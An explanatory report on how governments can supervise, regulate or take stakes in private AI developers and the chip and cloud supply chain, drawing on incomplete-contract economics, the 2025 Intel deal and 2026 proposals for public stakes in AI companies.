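# State ownership and oversight of private AI developers and computing power

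## What a state can own, direct or supervise in AI

Private companies build the most capable AI models, design the chips they run on and own most of the data centres that house those chips. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Governments have many ways to supervise or control both frontier developers and compute. They can demand information, forbid a release, refuse an export licence, put their own orders ahead of other customers', buy shares, or take over a company outright. Most of these powers are decades older than AI, and the best-known cases concern railways, carmakers and the atomic bomb.

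### The supply chain and its owners

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides the AI industry into five layers: computing hardware, infrastructure (data centres and cloud services), data tools, models, and applications.

The hardware layer has the most steps. A company such as Nvidia uses another company's software to design an accelerator, a processor built for AI calculations, and leaves the manufacturing to others. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) calls this the fabless model. A chip factory prints the processor onto silicon with machines from the Dutch company ASML. For the most advanced designs, the factory usually belongs to TSMC in Taiwan. Other companies make the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging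 joins the two. The finished chips go into servers in a data centre. A cloud provider rents the servers to a developer, which trains a model on them and sells users access to it. The few companies that own most of the world's large cloud data centres, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimated who holds each step, with figures as of July 2026:

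| Step | What it supplies | Who holds most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Tools for laying out a chip | Three firms, 74% |
| Accelerators | Processors for AI | Nvidia, about 86% |
| Lithography | Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, 100% |
| Fabrication | The most advanced processors | Factories in Taiwan, 92% |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% |
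| Packaging | Processor and memory joined in one unit | TSMC, 90% |
| Cloud | Computing for rent | Three hyperscalers, 63% |
| Models | Use of frontier models | Largest provider, 19% |

Akimitsu also compared the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and TSMC's 90% share of packaging gives 8,100. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which is more than the scores for the cloud (1,410) and the use of frontier models (about 1,150). The figure for models is much less certain than those for lithography and packaging, because it comes from OpenRouter, a single service that passes requests on to many models and whose customers may not be typical.

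When only one company can supply a product, the state with jurisdiction over that company has leverage over everyone further along the supply chain. China has used this kind of leverage with raw materials. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. As Akimitsu recounts, China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024.

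Most of the large companies in the chain are publicly traded. In Frost and colleagues' list of the twenty largest AI companies, only OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company ByteDance were privately held at the end of 2025, and Anthropic went public in November 2026. States also own some shares, such as the 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel that the US government acquired in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch's middle estimate is that Anthropic used the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure in the company's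 stock-market filing. Epoch also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Some companies that supply AI developers with computing power also own shares in them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock when the company went public, and that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it loans to pay for the equipment, bought about $1 billion. Google also competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly on chips of its own design. A government can therefore try to influence a developer through the company that rents out the servers or the one that makes the chips, without dealing with the developer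 itself.

### Profits, votes and legal authority

Owning a company normally brings both cash-flow rights and control rights. Cash-flow rights are a claim on the company's profits or sale value. Control rights are the power to make or block company decisions, usually through votes, board seats or a veto. Regulatory authority comes from law rather than ownership, so a government can use it on a company in which it owns nothing, but only as far as the law allows. For example, an agency may be able to stop a sale but have no say in who becomes chief executive.

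Anthropic's share structure shows how much shareholders' votes can differ from their share of the profits. The seven founders jointly hold one special share, called Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while all the ordinary Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Each founder keeps about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the listing, by Financial Express' count. New investors cannot dilute the founders' votes, because the founders' voting rights do not depend on their economic stake, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

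Under this structure, a public fund that bought 5% of the Class A shares would have a claim on 5% of whatever those shares earn and about 2.5% of the votes, too few to decide anything. If the state held only the Class F share, it could settle most shareholder votes with almost no claim on the profits, but the trust would still choose most of the directors. A state with no shares of either kind can still stop a product, as the US government did in June 2026 when it used export-control law to restrict access to Anthropic's model Fable 5.

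### From reporting duties to a state-run project

Between an ordinary private company and a government department lies a long range of arrangements. Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024), an essay on how the US government might come to control AI developers, sorts the possibilities into thirteen sets of policy levers. Several of the historical parallels below come from that essay; the cases of US Steel and Intel come from Sandler, in *State Capitalism in America*. In rough order of strength:

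1. Reporting: the developer must tell the government what it is doing. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president direct industrial capacity for national defence, to demand safety-test results and details of large computing clusters.
2. Testing: officials examine a model themselves. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day route for government access before release.
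3. Licensing: the developer may not train, release or export a model without permission, much as a drug company needs approval for a medicine.
4. Priority orders: the company must serve the government before its other customers.
5. Vetoes: the government can block named decisions, often through a golden share, a special share that carries the veto whatever its financial stake. The US government took one in 2025 as a condition of Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel.
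6. Minority stakes: the government owns part of the company, say 10 to 25 percent, with some influence over its direction. Intel is the nearest case in the chip industry.
7. Majority ownership: the government holds more than half the votes and has the last word on strategy, while private investors keep the rest. General Motors was in this position in 2009.
8. A state-run project: the government merges the developers' teams into a public agency and runs the work itself. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

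The order is only rough because the instruments confer different rights. Reporting, testing, licensing and priority orders all rest on legal authority. A golden share gives a government a control right but almost no financial interest. A minority stake adds cash-flow rights, but without votes it gives a government less power over the company than a licence that officials can refuse. Governments can also combine instruments, which may give them more power than any single instrument short of majority ownership.

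### Soft nationalization, and who decides on release

Nationalization ordinarily means that the state takes over both ownership and control of a private company. Cheng and Katzke use "soft nationalization" for a gradual process in which the state, as its national security worries grow, adds one partial instrument after another until it has the control it wants without full ownership. They offered this in 2024 as a forecast of American behaviour, not a recommendation. They thought a complete takeover unlikely because the United States could lose its technical lead, because the largest AI companies are each worth more than a trillion dollars and have integrated their AI work with the rest of their business, and because cheaper instruments would probably suffice.

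A reader named Akash objected, in a comment on the essay, that these reasons apply only in normal times. He argued that if the US government became frightened enough of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it would get around the legal and financial obstacles and end up with full nationalization or something hard to distinguish from it. The reply was that ownership is different from control, and that a government can have a great deal of say over the uses of AI that affect national security while owning little or nothing. This answers part of the objection, but it does not show that partial control would be enough in a real emergency, and nobody yet has the evidence to settle that.

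The term "nationalization" is also too broad. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts subsidies, government purchasing, export controls and the allocation of computing time as forms of nationalization, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. That is surely true under such a wide definition, but the same word then covers both reporting requirements and seizure. Banks have filed reports for generations without being considered state property. It helps to ask which right the state has gained from each measure.

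The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) identifies the authority to decide whether a model is released, to whom, and under what safeguards as the most important right. The article describes state control escalating in three stages. The state first learns what developers are doing through reports and tests. It then requires its permission for some training runs and releases. Finally, it brings developers into its own operations through classified work, secure facilities and priority access to chips and power. The company can remain privately owned through all three stages, and formal seizure becomes a serious option only if they fail or a crisis intervenes.

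The Fable 5 restriction is the article's main evidence. Anthropic had judged the model ready for the public, but the government thought users could get around its safeguards, and there was no settled procedure for deciding who was right. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials to the problem, which suggests that companies hosting a model may also gain a say in its release.

This is one episode, and many of its details remain classified or in dispute. Still, the general point seems right, at least for the dangers that arise when outsiders get hold of a model. A government with a tenth of the shares and no authority over release could do little about those dangers. But authority over release brings in no money, and a check at release does not govern what a developer does with a model internally before then.

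### What governments want from control

Governments give four main reasons for stepping in, and an instrument that serves one of them can be useless for another.

Military security comes up most often in the United States. The state wants the best models for its own armed forces and intelligence services, and wants to keep them from rivals. For this it needs assured access and the power to refuse exports, and owning shares in a company adds little to either. One tool for refusing exports is the is-informed letter, in which the US Commerce Department tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a given export.

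Safety means preventing serious harm from the models, whether through misuse or the developer's mistakes. It requires information, independent tests and the power to delay a release. Safety and security can conflict. In early 2026 the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic because the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to the Cairo Review, the dispute was about who gets to set such limits. A government that wins such a dispute has more control over the technology, but there may be fewer limits on its use.

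A third aim is to give the public a share of the gains. If AI makes a few companies very rich, citizens may want part of the money, especially where public funds, electricity or computing helped to earn it. Sandler quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on creating "assets for the American people rather than debt". For this aim, cash-flow rights matter, and voting rights may do harm. Kalash argues for small passive stakes held in a separate public fund, because a state that profits from a company may hesitate to investigate it, fine it or break it up. A tax would also raise money, without giving the state a reason to protect one company from its competitors.

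The last aim is independence from foreign suppliers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that when the US government restricted Fable 5, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. It concludes that access to such models is a privilege granted by the state where they are made. *Sovereign AI* (2025) records that the European Commission had already called in 2025 for investment to reduce Europe's reliance on outside providers of AI and cloud services. As a policy, sovereign AI means models or compute that a state can keep using without another state's permission. Owning shares in an American developer does not provide that, since the developer would still have to obey American law. The state needs data centres on its own soil, its own copies of the model files, and people who can run the models.

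Even then the independence is partial, because a country can own every data centre within its borders and still be unable to replace the chips when they wear out. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a survey of 1,246 AI companies in 32 economies, found that most economies specialise in a few layers of the chain. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that American chip designers and cloud companies also depend on Asian factories, which in turn depend on foreign equipment and materials.

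## When ownership gives more control than regulation or contract

A government that wants something from a private company can buy it under a contract or require it by law. The economic case for ownership starts from the gaps in both. Nobody can list every situation that might come up over ten years, so every long contract is incomplete, the economists' term for a contract that leaves some decisions open.

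*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines ownership as holding the residual rights over property, which are the rights to decide everything a contract does not mention. A contract can give a customer specific rights over someone else's property, but the owner keeps the rest. In the paper's simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If the book sells unexpectedly well and the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one and can charge more for it.

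*Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two owners sign a long-term contract for coal, but they cannot name every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows it. The mine's owner can now demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the plant's owner even more. Economists call this hold-up. If the plant's owner had bought the mine, it could order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refused.

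Buying the mine also gives its manager less reason to look for better ways to run it. A manager who owns the mine profits from any improvement. As an employee, the same manager needs the new owner's permission to make the change, and the owner can take part of the gain. Grossman and Hart add that owners cannot commit to intervening only when it helps, because residual rights cover the cases that nobody could describe beforehand. A state that bought an AI developer and promised to leave its scientists alone would face this problem.

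Ownership also changes whom the staff try to please. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, point out that an owner can dismiss individual workers, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. In one of their examples, a yacht's chef could spend 100 learning a cuisine that a rich passenger would value at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the passenger, expects only a third of the value, or 80, and does not learn the cuisine. If the passenger owns it, the chef expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine. By the same logic, engineers at a state-owned AI developer would have more reason to acquire skills that mainly the state values, such as protecting model files from foreign spies.

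Ownership gives control through physical and other non-human assets, so that control is weak where the people are hard to replace. Hart notes that buying a mine is of little use if only its current staff can run it. A state that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would get the model files and the data centre leases, but the researchers could resign.

*The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998) objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The objection seems at least as serious for states, since the "owner" of a state-owned company is in practice a minister, an agency or a fund manager, and these may want different things. Hart also discusses Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's result that a clever enough contract could make ownership unnecessary. Under such a contract, one side declares its costs, the other can challenge the figure, and whoever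 is wrong pays a fine. Hart knows of no real contract that works this way.

### The model of public and private provision

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) applied these ideas to the choice between a public agency and a private contractor, with prisons as the main case. In its model, one manager runs the facility and can put effort into cost cuts that lower quality, such as hiring cheaper guards, and into improvements that raise quality by more than they cost. The contract is too vague to require or forbid either.

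A private owner can make the cost cut without approval. The improvement earns the owner money only if the government agrees to pay for it, and the two sides are assumed to split its value equally. A public manager needs approval for both. The government could also replace the manager and keep part of the idea's value, which further reduces the manager's share.

Write *e* for the effort spent on cost cuts and *i* for the effort spent on improvements. The cut saves *c(e)* and does harm *b(e)*, and the improvement is worth *β(i)*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how hard the public manager is to replace. Each party then tries to make a different sum as large as possible:

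- Society: *c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*
- Private owner: *c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*
- Public manager: *(λ/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i*

The private owner does not count the harm *b(e)*, and so puts too much effort into cutting costs. The owner also puts too little into improvements, because half their value goes to the government. The public manager takes the harm into account but gets too small a share of any gain to put enough effort into either. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is always cheaper in this model, but its quality may be higher or lower.

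Suppose a cost cut saves 10 but does harm *h* that no contract can specify, and an improvement costs 4 and is worth 12. A private owner makes the cut because it keeps the whole saving. It also makes the improvement, because its half of the value is 6, which is more than the cost of 4. The total gain to society is 10 − *h* + 12 − 4, or 18 − *h*.

A public manager running the same facility would receive a quarter of any net social gain (λ is one half). A quarter of 12 is only 3, too little for the manager to make the improvement. If *h* is above 10, the cut does more harm than good, so the manager does not make the cut either and the total gain is zero. Public ownership therefore does better only when *h* is above 18. Between 10 and 18, the private owner makes a harmful cut, but the improvement outweighs the net harm.

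A rule can do better than both if a regulator can name the harm, an inspector can verify it, and the private owner must pay for it. The owner then drops any cost cut that does more harm than it saves, but still makes the improvement. The table leaves out the cost of inspection.

| Harm *h* | Private owner, no rule | Public manager | Private owner who pays for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 5 | 13 |
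| 12 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 | −2 | 0 | 8 |

These results depend on the public manager's incentives. If the manager received half of any net gain, they would make the improvement, and public ownership would then do better than unregulated private ownership whenever *h* exceeded 10.

The example also departs from the original model, in which Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cut never exceeds the savings and let the two sides bargain afterwards. If they could bargain here, a government facing a harm of 20 could pay the owner slightly more than 10 to give up the cut, and private ownership would again be the better choice. But the government can make that offer only if it learns of the cut before the damage happens.

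The evidence on prisons was thin, as Hart and colleagues admit. Private prisons were perhaps 10 percent cheaper. In one Tennessee comparison, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 at two public ones. The state's evaluation rated all three highly and played down the difference because the prisons may have reported injuries differently.

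### Which AI harms a rule can reach

Hart and colleagues remark in a footnote that any regulatory policy is a kind of incomplete contract. How well regulation can control AI therefore depends on which harms a regulator can describe in advance and check.

Some obligations are fairly easy to specify and check. A rule can require a developer to report every training run above a set amount of computing power, keep model files on machines with specified protections, run a fixed set of tests before release, and report a break-in within three days. An inspector can check each of these against records or by repeating the tests.

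It is much harder to write a rule about how much effort testers must make. A model that fails at a dangerous task in a test may succeed when someone prompts it more skilfully or gives it better tools, so a developer can save money on testing and still pass. A rule also cannot list dangerous abilities that nobody has thought of, and it can do little to specify how carefully engineers train a model or whether managers stop a promising project when the evidence is unclear.

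Prison standards had the same weakness. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards, and most required a written policy without specifying what it should contain. They were precise about meals but vague about the use of force. A law that requires AI developers to publish a safety plan, without specifying what the plan must achieve, would share this weakness.

Competition can sometimes replace both rules and state ownership. If customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, a private owner loses sales when cost cuts make the product worse. This works for the qualities of an AI model that customers notice, such as whether the code it writes runs, but not for harm to outsiders. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may have no dealings with the company whose model helped the attacker.

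Hart and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about two services that resemble frontier AI. They favour private companies for designing weapons, because innovation matters a great deal and a contract can state how a weapon must perform. They favour public control of the armed forces, because a government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss them at once, whereas with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late.

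A developer is more like the weapons company if its dangers show up in tests, and more like the army if its models could do serious damage before anyone could prove a violation. The second case seems the best argument for public ownership, though the argument is weaker because a law can also let officials act on suspicion, as export-control law did in the case of Fable 5. Such a broad power fills some of the gaps in the rules, much as residual rights do, but it does not let officials replace a manager or redirect the research, which an owner could do.

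Better tests would also weaken the case for ownership. Once researchers find a reliable way to measure a danger that previously only an owner could prevent, a regulator can police it too.

### What ownership costs

The public manager in the model has weak incentives because the government can replace them. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* gives a different explanation, which is that public managers lack control rights and the state has rational reasons to be softer about their budgets. The economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" to describe an organisation's situation when it expects the state to cover its losses.

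A state can have good reason to keep funding a project that loses money overall. Suppose a public AI laboratory has spent $3 billion on a training run and needs another $1 billion to finish a model worth $2 billion. Finishing makes sense because the remaining work costs $1 billion less than the model is worth. But the whole project loses $2 billion, and a manager who expects the second payment has little reason to avoid such projects. Private investors can make the same mistake, but they are more likely to run out of money.

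Politicians may also use a company for their own ends. Hart and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Shleifer and Vishny, describe how politicians can use state-owned companies to give jobs or high wages to groups whose votes they want, which leads them to keep too much in public hands. Corruption instead encourages privatisation, because a politician can collect a larger bribe by selling a public asset cheaply than by appointing someone to manage it. With AI, politicians might put a data centre in a district that the governing party needs to win, or ask a state-owned developer for a model that flatters the government.

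A state that owns shares in a company it regulates also loses money when its regulation lowers the company's value. If delaying a model by three months would take $20 billion off the developer's value, a state with 10 percent of the shares would lose $2 billion, and a state with 60 percent would lose $12 billion. The loss would appear in the public accounts at once, but an accident prevented by the delay would not appear anywhere. Fines become weaker too, because a state with 60 percent of the shares bears 60 cents of every dollar it collects, and a fine on a company it owns outright only moves money between public accounts. The state may also be tempted to go easier on its own company than on that company's competitors.

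Kalash suggests a separate fund with small passive holdings, which would reduce this conflict, though less so if the fund and the regulator answer to the same minister. Selling the shares would not remove the conflict entirely, because a government with no shares may still go easy on a developer to gain tax revenue, military advantage or prestige.

Defenders of public ownership can reply that ordinary regulation is no better, because companies lobby regulators and know far more than the regulators do. Hart and colleagues describe a New Jersey detention centre that the company ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR told its guards not to share information with the officials who worked on the premises, and encouraged the service to reassign an officer who had complained. The service failed to enforce the contract, and in June 1995 there was a riot. An AI developer could probably hide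 information from its inspectors more easily, because its work is harder for outsiders to understand.

That is a fair reply, but it shows only that regulation can fail. A state does not automatically learn more about a company by owning it. Grossman and Hart assume that an owner can carry out the same audits on a company whether it is a subsidiary or a separate firm, although they allow that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right. A government with no legal power to inspect an AI developer might gain that power by buying it, but one that already has the power would mainly need people who can understand what they find, and it would still need them as an owner.

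### How state-owned companies perform

Economists have compared state-owned and private companies for decades, and have usually concluded that state-owned companies are less efficient. Megginson and Netter (1999), in *From State to Market*, surveyed the studies of privatization, the sale of state companies to private owners. *Public versus Private Ownership*, another review, found the theory more ambiguous than the empirical studies about the merits of private ownership. It also examines whether competition matters more than ownership. The two effects are hard to separate because governments have often sold companies and opened their markets to competitors at about the same time.

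Governments may tend to take over or keep weak companies, which would make state ownership look worse than it is, and there is some evidence of this. The drawbacks of state ownership also appear to be smaller where the state holds only a minority of shares.

*State-Owned Enterprises in Developed Market Economies* (Del Bo, Florio and colleagues, 2025) reviews the last two decades and covers innovation and environmental performance as well as profits and productivity. It also considers how institutions help explain the results, so the quality of the government that owns a company may matter as well as public ownership itself.

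This evidence applies only partly to AI. Many of the studies concern electricity, telephones, transport and other industries whose products change slowly. A leading AI model can be out of date within months, so slow approvals and weak incentives to improve would probably do more harm at an AI developer than at a water company. State ownership may therefore slow a frontier developer more than the usual finding suggests.

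Profit and productivity figures also leave out most of the harm that would justify public ownership. In the worked example with a harm of 20, the private owner earns 12 (the saving of 10, plus 6 for the improvement, minus its cost of 4), so a study of profitability would count the company as a success even though society as a whole loses 2.

The findings on research are more relevant to AI. After privatization, companies have tended to spend less on research and get more and better patents for their money, apparently because they moved toward work with a commercial use. That is a good trade for most products, but an AI developer under the same pressure might cut research that brings in no customers, including much of the work on preventing rare accidents. A government could pay for that work directly without buying the company.

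## Minority stakes, public wealth funds and golden shares

A government can own part of a company without running it. In AI and its supply chain, states have so far taken or discussed fairly small holdings, such as 10% of a chipmaker, 5% of OpenAI, or a special share with a veto but no claim on profits. Most research on state ownership covers larger holdings, so the best evidence on these smaller ones comes from the terms of recent deals.

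### How a state gets shares

The simplest way for a government to get a minority stake in a company is to buy shares. Money paid for new shares goes to the company, which can spend it on factories or chips, while money paid for existing shares goes to whoever sold them. Either way, the government normally gets the votes that come with the shares.

A state can also turn a grant into an investment. A company that expected a $1 billion grant then has to issue shares to get the money. The existing shareholders lose because each owns a smaller part of a company that has no more money than it expected. The state gains the shares, but it may give up conditions it had attached to the grant.

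A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If that price is $20 and the shares trade at $60, the holder can make $40 on each share. The warrant gives the holder no votes until they use it to buy shares. The government and the company can also agree that the warrant can be used only if the company does something the government wants to prevent.

A company can also donate shares to the state, choosing what kind to give, and may offer shares without votes. If a law instead makes the company pay a tax in shares, the legislature decides what rights the state receives. Under such a tax, a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to give the state a half stake, because issuing 50 would give it only a third.

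A government that only wants money does not need shares. Since January 2026, a US licensing rule has required companies to pay the government part of their proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China, an estimated 15 to 20 percent according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. The Treasury thus earns money from Nvidia's sales without voting rights or an ownership stake in the company.

### The terms of the Intel deal

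Intel makes its own processors in the United States and is building factories, called foundries, to make chips for other companies. It had missed most of the AI boom and needed money. Under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, the government had awarded Intel billions of dollars but paid out only $2.2 billion.

On August 22, 2025, Intel agreed to issue up to 433,323,000 new shares to the Commerce Department for $8.87 billion, or $20.47 a share. The government had already awarded all of this money, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice filed with the US securities regulator. About $5.7 billion was unpaid CHIPS Act grants, and about $3.2 billion was funding for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

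Intel issued 274.6 million shares in exchange for the grants and put the other 158.7 million into escrow, where they stay until the Secure Enclave money arrives. If some of that money never arrives, for whatever reason, the government still receives half of the shares left in escrow and Intel cancels the rest. If Intel received none of the Secure Enclave money, the government would get about 79 million shares without paying for them.

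The figure of 9.9 percent also seems slightly too high. The deal included a warrant for 240.5 million further shares, which Intel described as 5 percent of the company. That implies a total of 4.81 billion shares, apparently counted after the deal. The government's 433.3 million shares are 9.0 percent of that total and 9.9 percent of the smaller number that existed before. Nvidia's purchase of another 214.8 million Intel shares in December 2025 would have reduced the government's stake to about 8.6 percent, if nothing else changed.

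The government got very little say over Intel. Intel's press release (2025) described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's candidates and proposals and against any others. It can vote freely only if the law requires it, if Intel would break the agreement or be unable to keep it, or if a proposal would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

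Government votes for Intel's board make the company's managers harder to remove. If the government casts 9 percent of the votes for the board, shareholders who want a new director need about 55 percent of the remaining votes to win. Intel's filing lists other shareholders' loss of influence among the deal's risks.

Of the deal's terms, the warrant comes closest to letting the government steer Intel. It lets the government buy shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, and it expires after five years. At Intel's closing price of $62.54 on December 1, 2026, using the warrant would have earned the government about $10 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

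The warrant heavily penalizes Intel for selling the factories, but Intel could still sell if a buyer offered enough. The penalty also shrinks as Intel's share price falls, and it disappears below $20. The deterrent would therefore be weakest when Intel was in serious trouble and had the most reason to sell.

In the deal, the government also gave up its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion in grants it had already paid Intel and to share in profits. It also released Intel from most of its obligations under the old grant agreement, as far as the law allows. According to the news outlet SAN, Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the administration for failing to secure worker protections that the CHIPS Act had guaranteed. On these points, the government had more control over Intel as a grant-giver than it has as its largest shareholder.

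### How the government got Intel to agree

On August 7, 2025, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. After Tan visited the White House, Trump praised him. A shareholder lawsuit has since made minutes of Intel's board meetings public, and *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion column, gives details from them.

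On August 18 a Commerce Department official phoned Intel's chief financial officer and told him the offer was not a negotiation. The official said that rejecting it would have unpredictable consequences and that the board should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". The board wanted to renegotiate but eventually accepted the terms.

Shareholders suing over the Intel deal call it extortion. Intel and the Commerce Department say it was legal, and the department cites a clause in the CHIPS Act that lets it enter into whatever transactions may be necessary. But Intel warned in a filing that a court, Congress or a later administration could find all or part of the deal unauthorised.

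The column is hostile to the deal, and the minutes come from one side's court papers. But if they are accurate, the government had most of its power over Intel before it owned any shares. It was holding back billions of dollars that Intel needed, and the president had just attacked the chief executive by name.

### What the Intel stake is worth

The government's shares have gained and lost tens of billions of dollars in value. The figures below come from Phillips (2026), *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, and, for December, from the Los Angeles Times. They count all 433.3 million shares, including those that went into escrow.

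| Date | Price per share | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (deal) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| June 22, 2026 (record close) | $140.94 | $61 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | $56.28 | $24 billion |
| December 1, 2026 | $62.54 | $27.1 billion |

Intel's stock fell 29 percent on October 30, and the US government's stake lost about $12 billion in value, according to The Washington Post's *The trouble with the US government holding Intel stock* (2026).

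Trump has said that the stake made the country about $60 billion. At the June record, the gain over the purchase price was only about $52 billion, and by December it had fallen to about $18 billion. The gain is unrealized until the government sells. The government could not sell during the first year, and since then it has had to use broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells the shares to many investors.

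An $18 billion paper gain is still a good return on money that the government was going to give away, but it is weak evidence that the government made Intel a better company. The chip companies Arm and Marvell also reached record share prices in June, and by November Arm had fallen 60 percent and Marvell 55 percent, so much of the swing in Intel's price probably came from investors' changing hopes for AI. The deal was meant to increase chipmaking in the United States, and the share price is a poor measure of that.

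The Defense Department's deal with MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets from them, has a different design. In July 2025 the department agreed to buy $400 million of the company's convertible preferred stock, which it can exchange for ordinary shares, along with a ten-year warrant to buy more. Converting the stock and using the warrant would give the department about 15 percent of the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*. The department also guaranteed a minimum price for the company's main rare-earth product for ten years and promised to buy the magnets from a planned factory. Those promises do more to get the factory built than the shares do, because they let MP Materials count on steady income even if Chinese producers cut their prices.

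By late 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted federal stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Its June count was about 20. Earlier governments also took stakes, including in carmakers and hundreds of banks around 2008, but usually in a crisis and with Congress's approval. Many of the new stakes have no act of Congress authorizing them and no plan for selling them.

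### Proposals for a public share in AI developers

None of the proposals for the US government to take a stake in American AI developers had led to one by late September 2026, when TIME asked Trump why not. The proposals differ a good deal in size and in how firm the evidence for them is.

In April 2026 OpenAI called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in economic growth from AI. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other executives had suggested a more specific plan, in which each leading American developer would put 5 percent of its shares into a fund. The fund would be like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and helps to pay an annual dividend to residents.

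The July report is based on accounts from two unnamed people who described "early conversations". Neither OpenAI nor the White House responded when CNN asked about it, according to *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). The plan might need an act of Congress, and no other developer had publicly agreed to join.

Altman made his offer just after the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. A gift of shares worth tens of billions of dollars, from a company waiting for permission to sell its products, could easily look like a payment for better treatment. This would be less of a worry if a law required the same contribution from every large developer and gave them nothing in return.

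Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced on June 2, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The public fund would get votes, board seats and dividends (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). SAN valued the fund at $7 trillion and found that the bill had not had a committee hearing by July. The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, which makes a hearing more likely, but the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

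On June 5, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies, which would make the public "a partnership in this revolution". Later that month he said that such stakes would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). In a TIME interview conducted on September 28 and published on October 1, he ruled out nationalizing the leading developers, but when asked about taking shares in them he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in that company.

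In November Trump said publicly that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia. Unnamed White House officials told the news site Semafor that he had also raised the idea privately with his staff. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that Nvidia has no grants for the government to convert. Washington would have to pay for the shares, be given them, or find another way to pressure the company.

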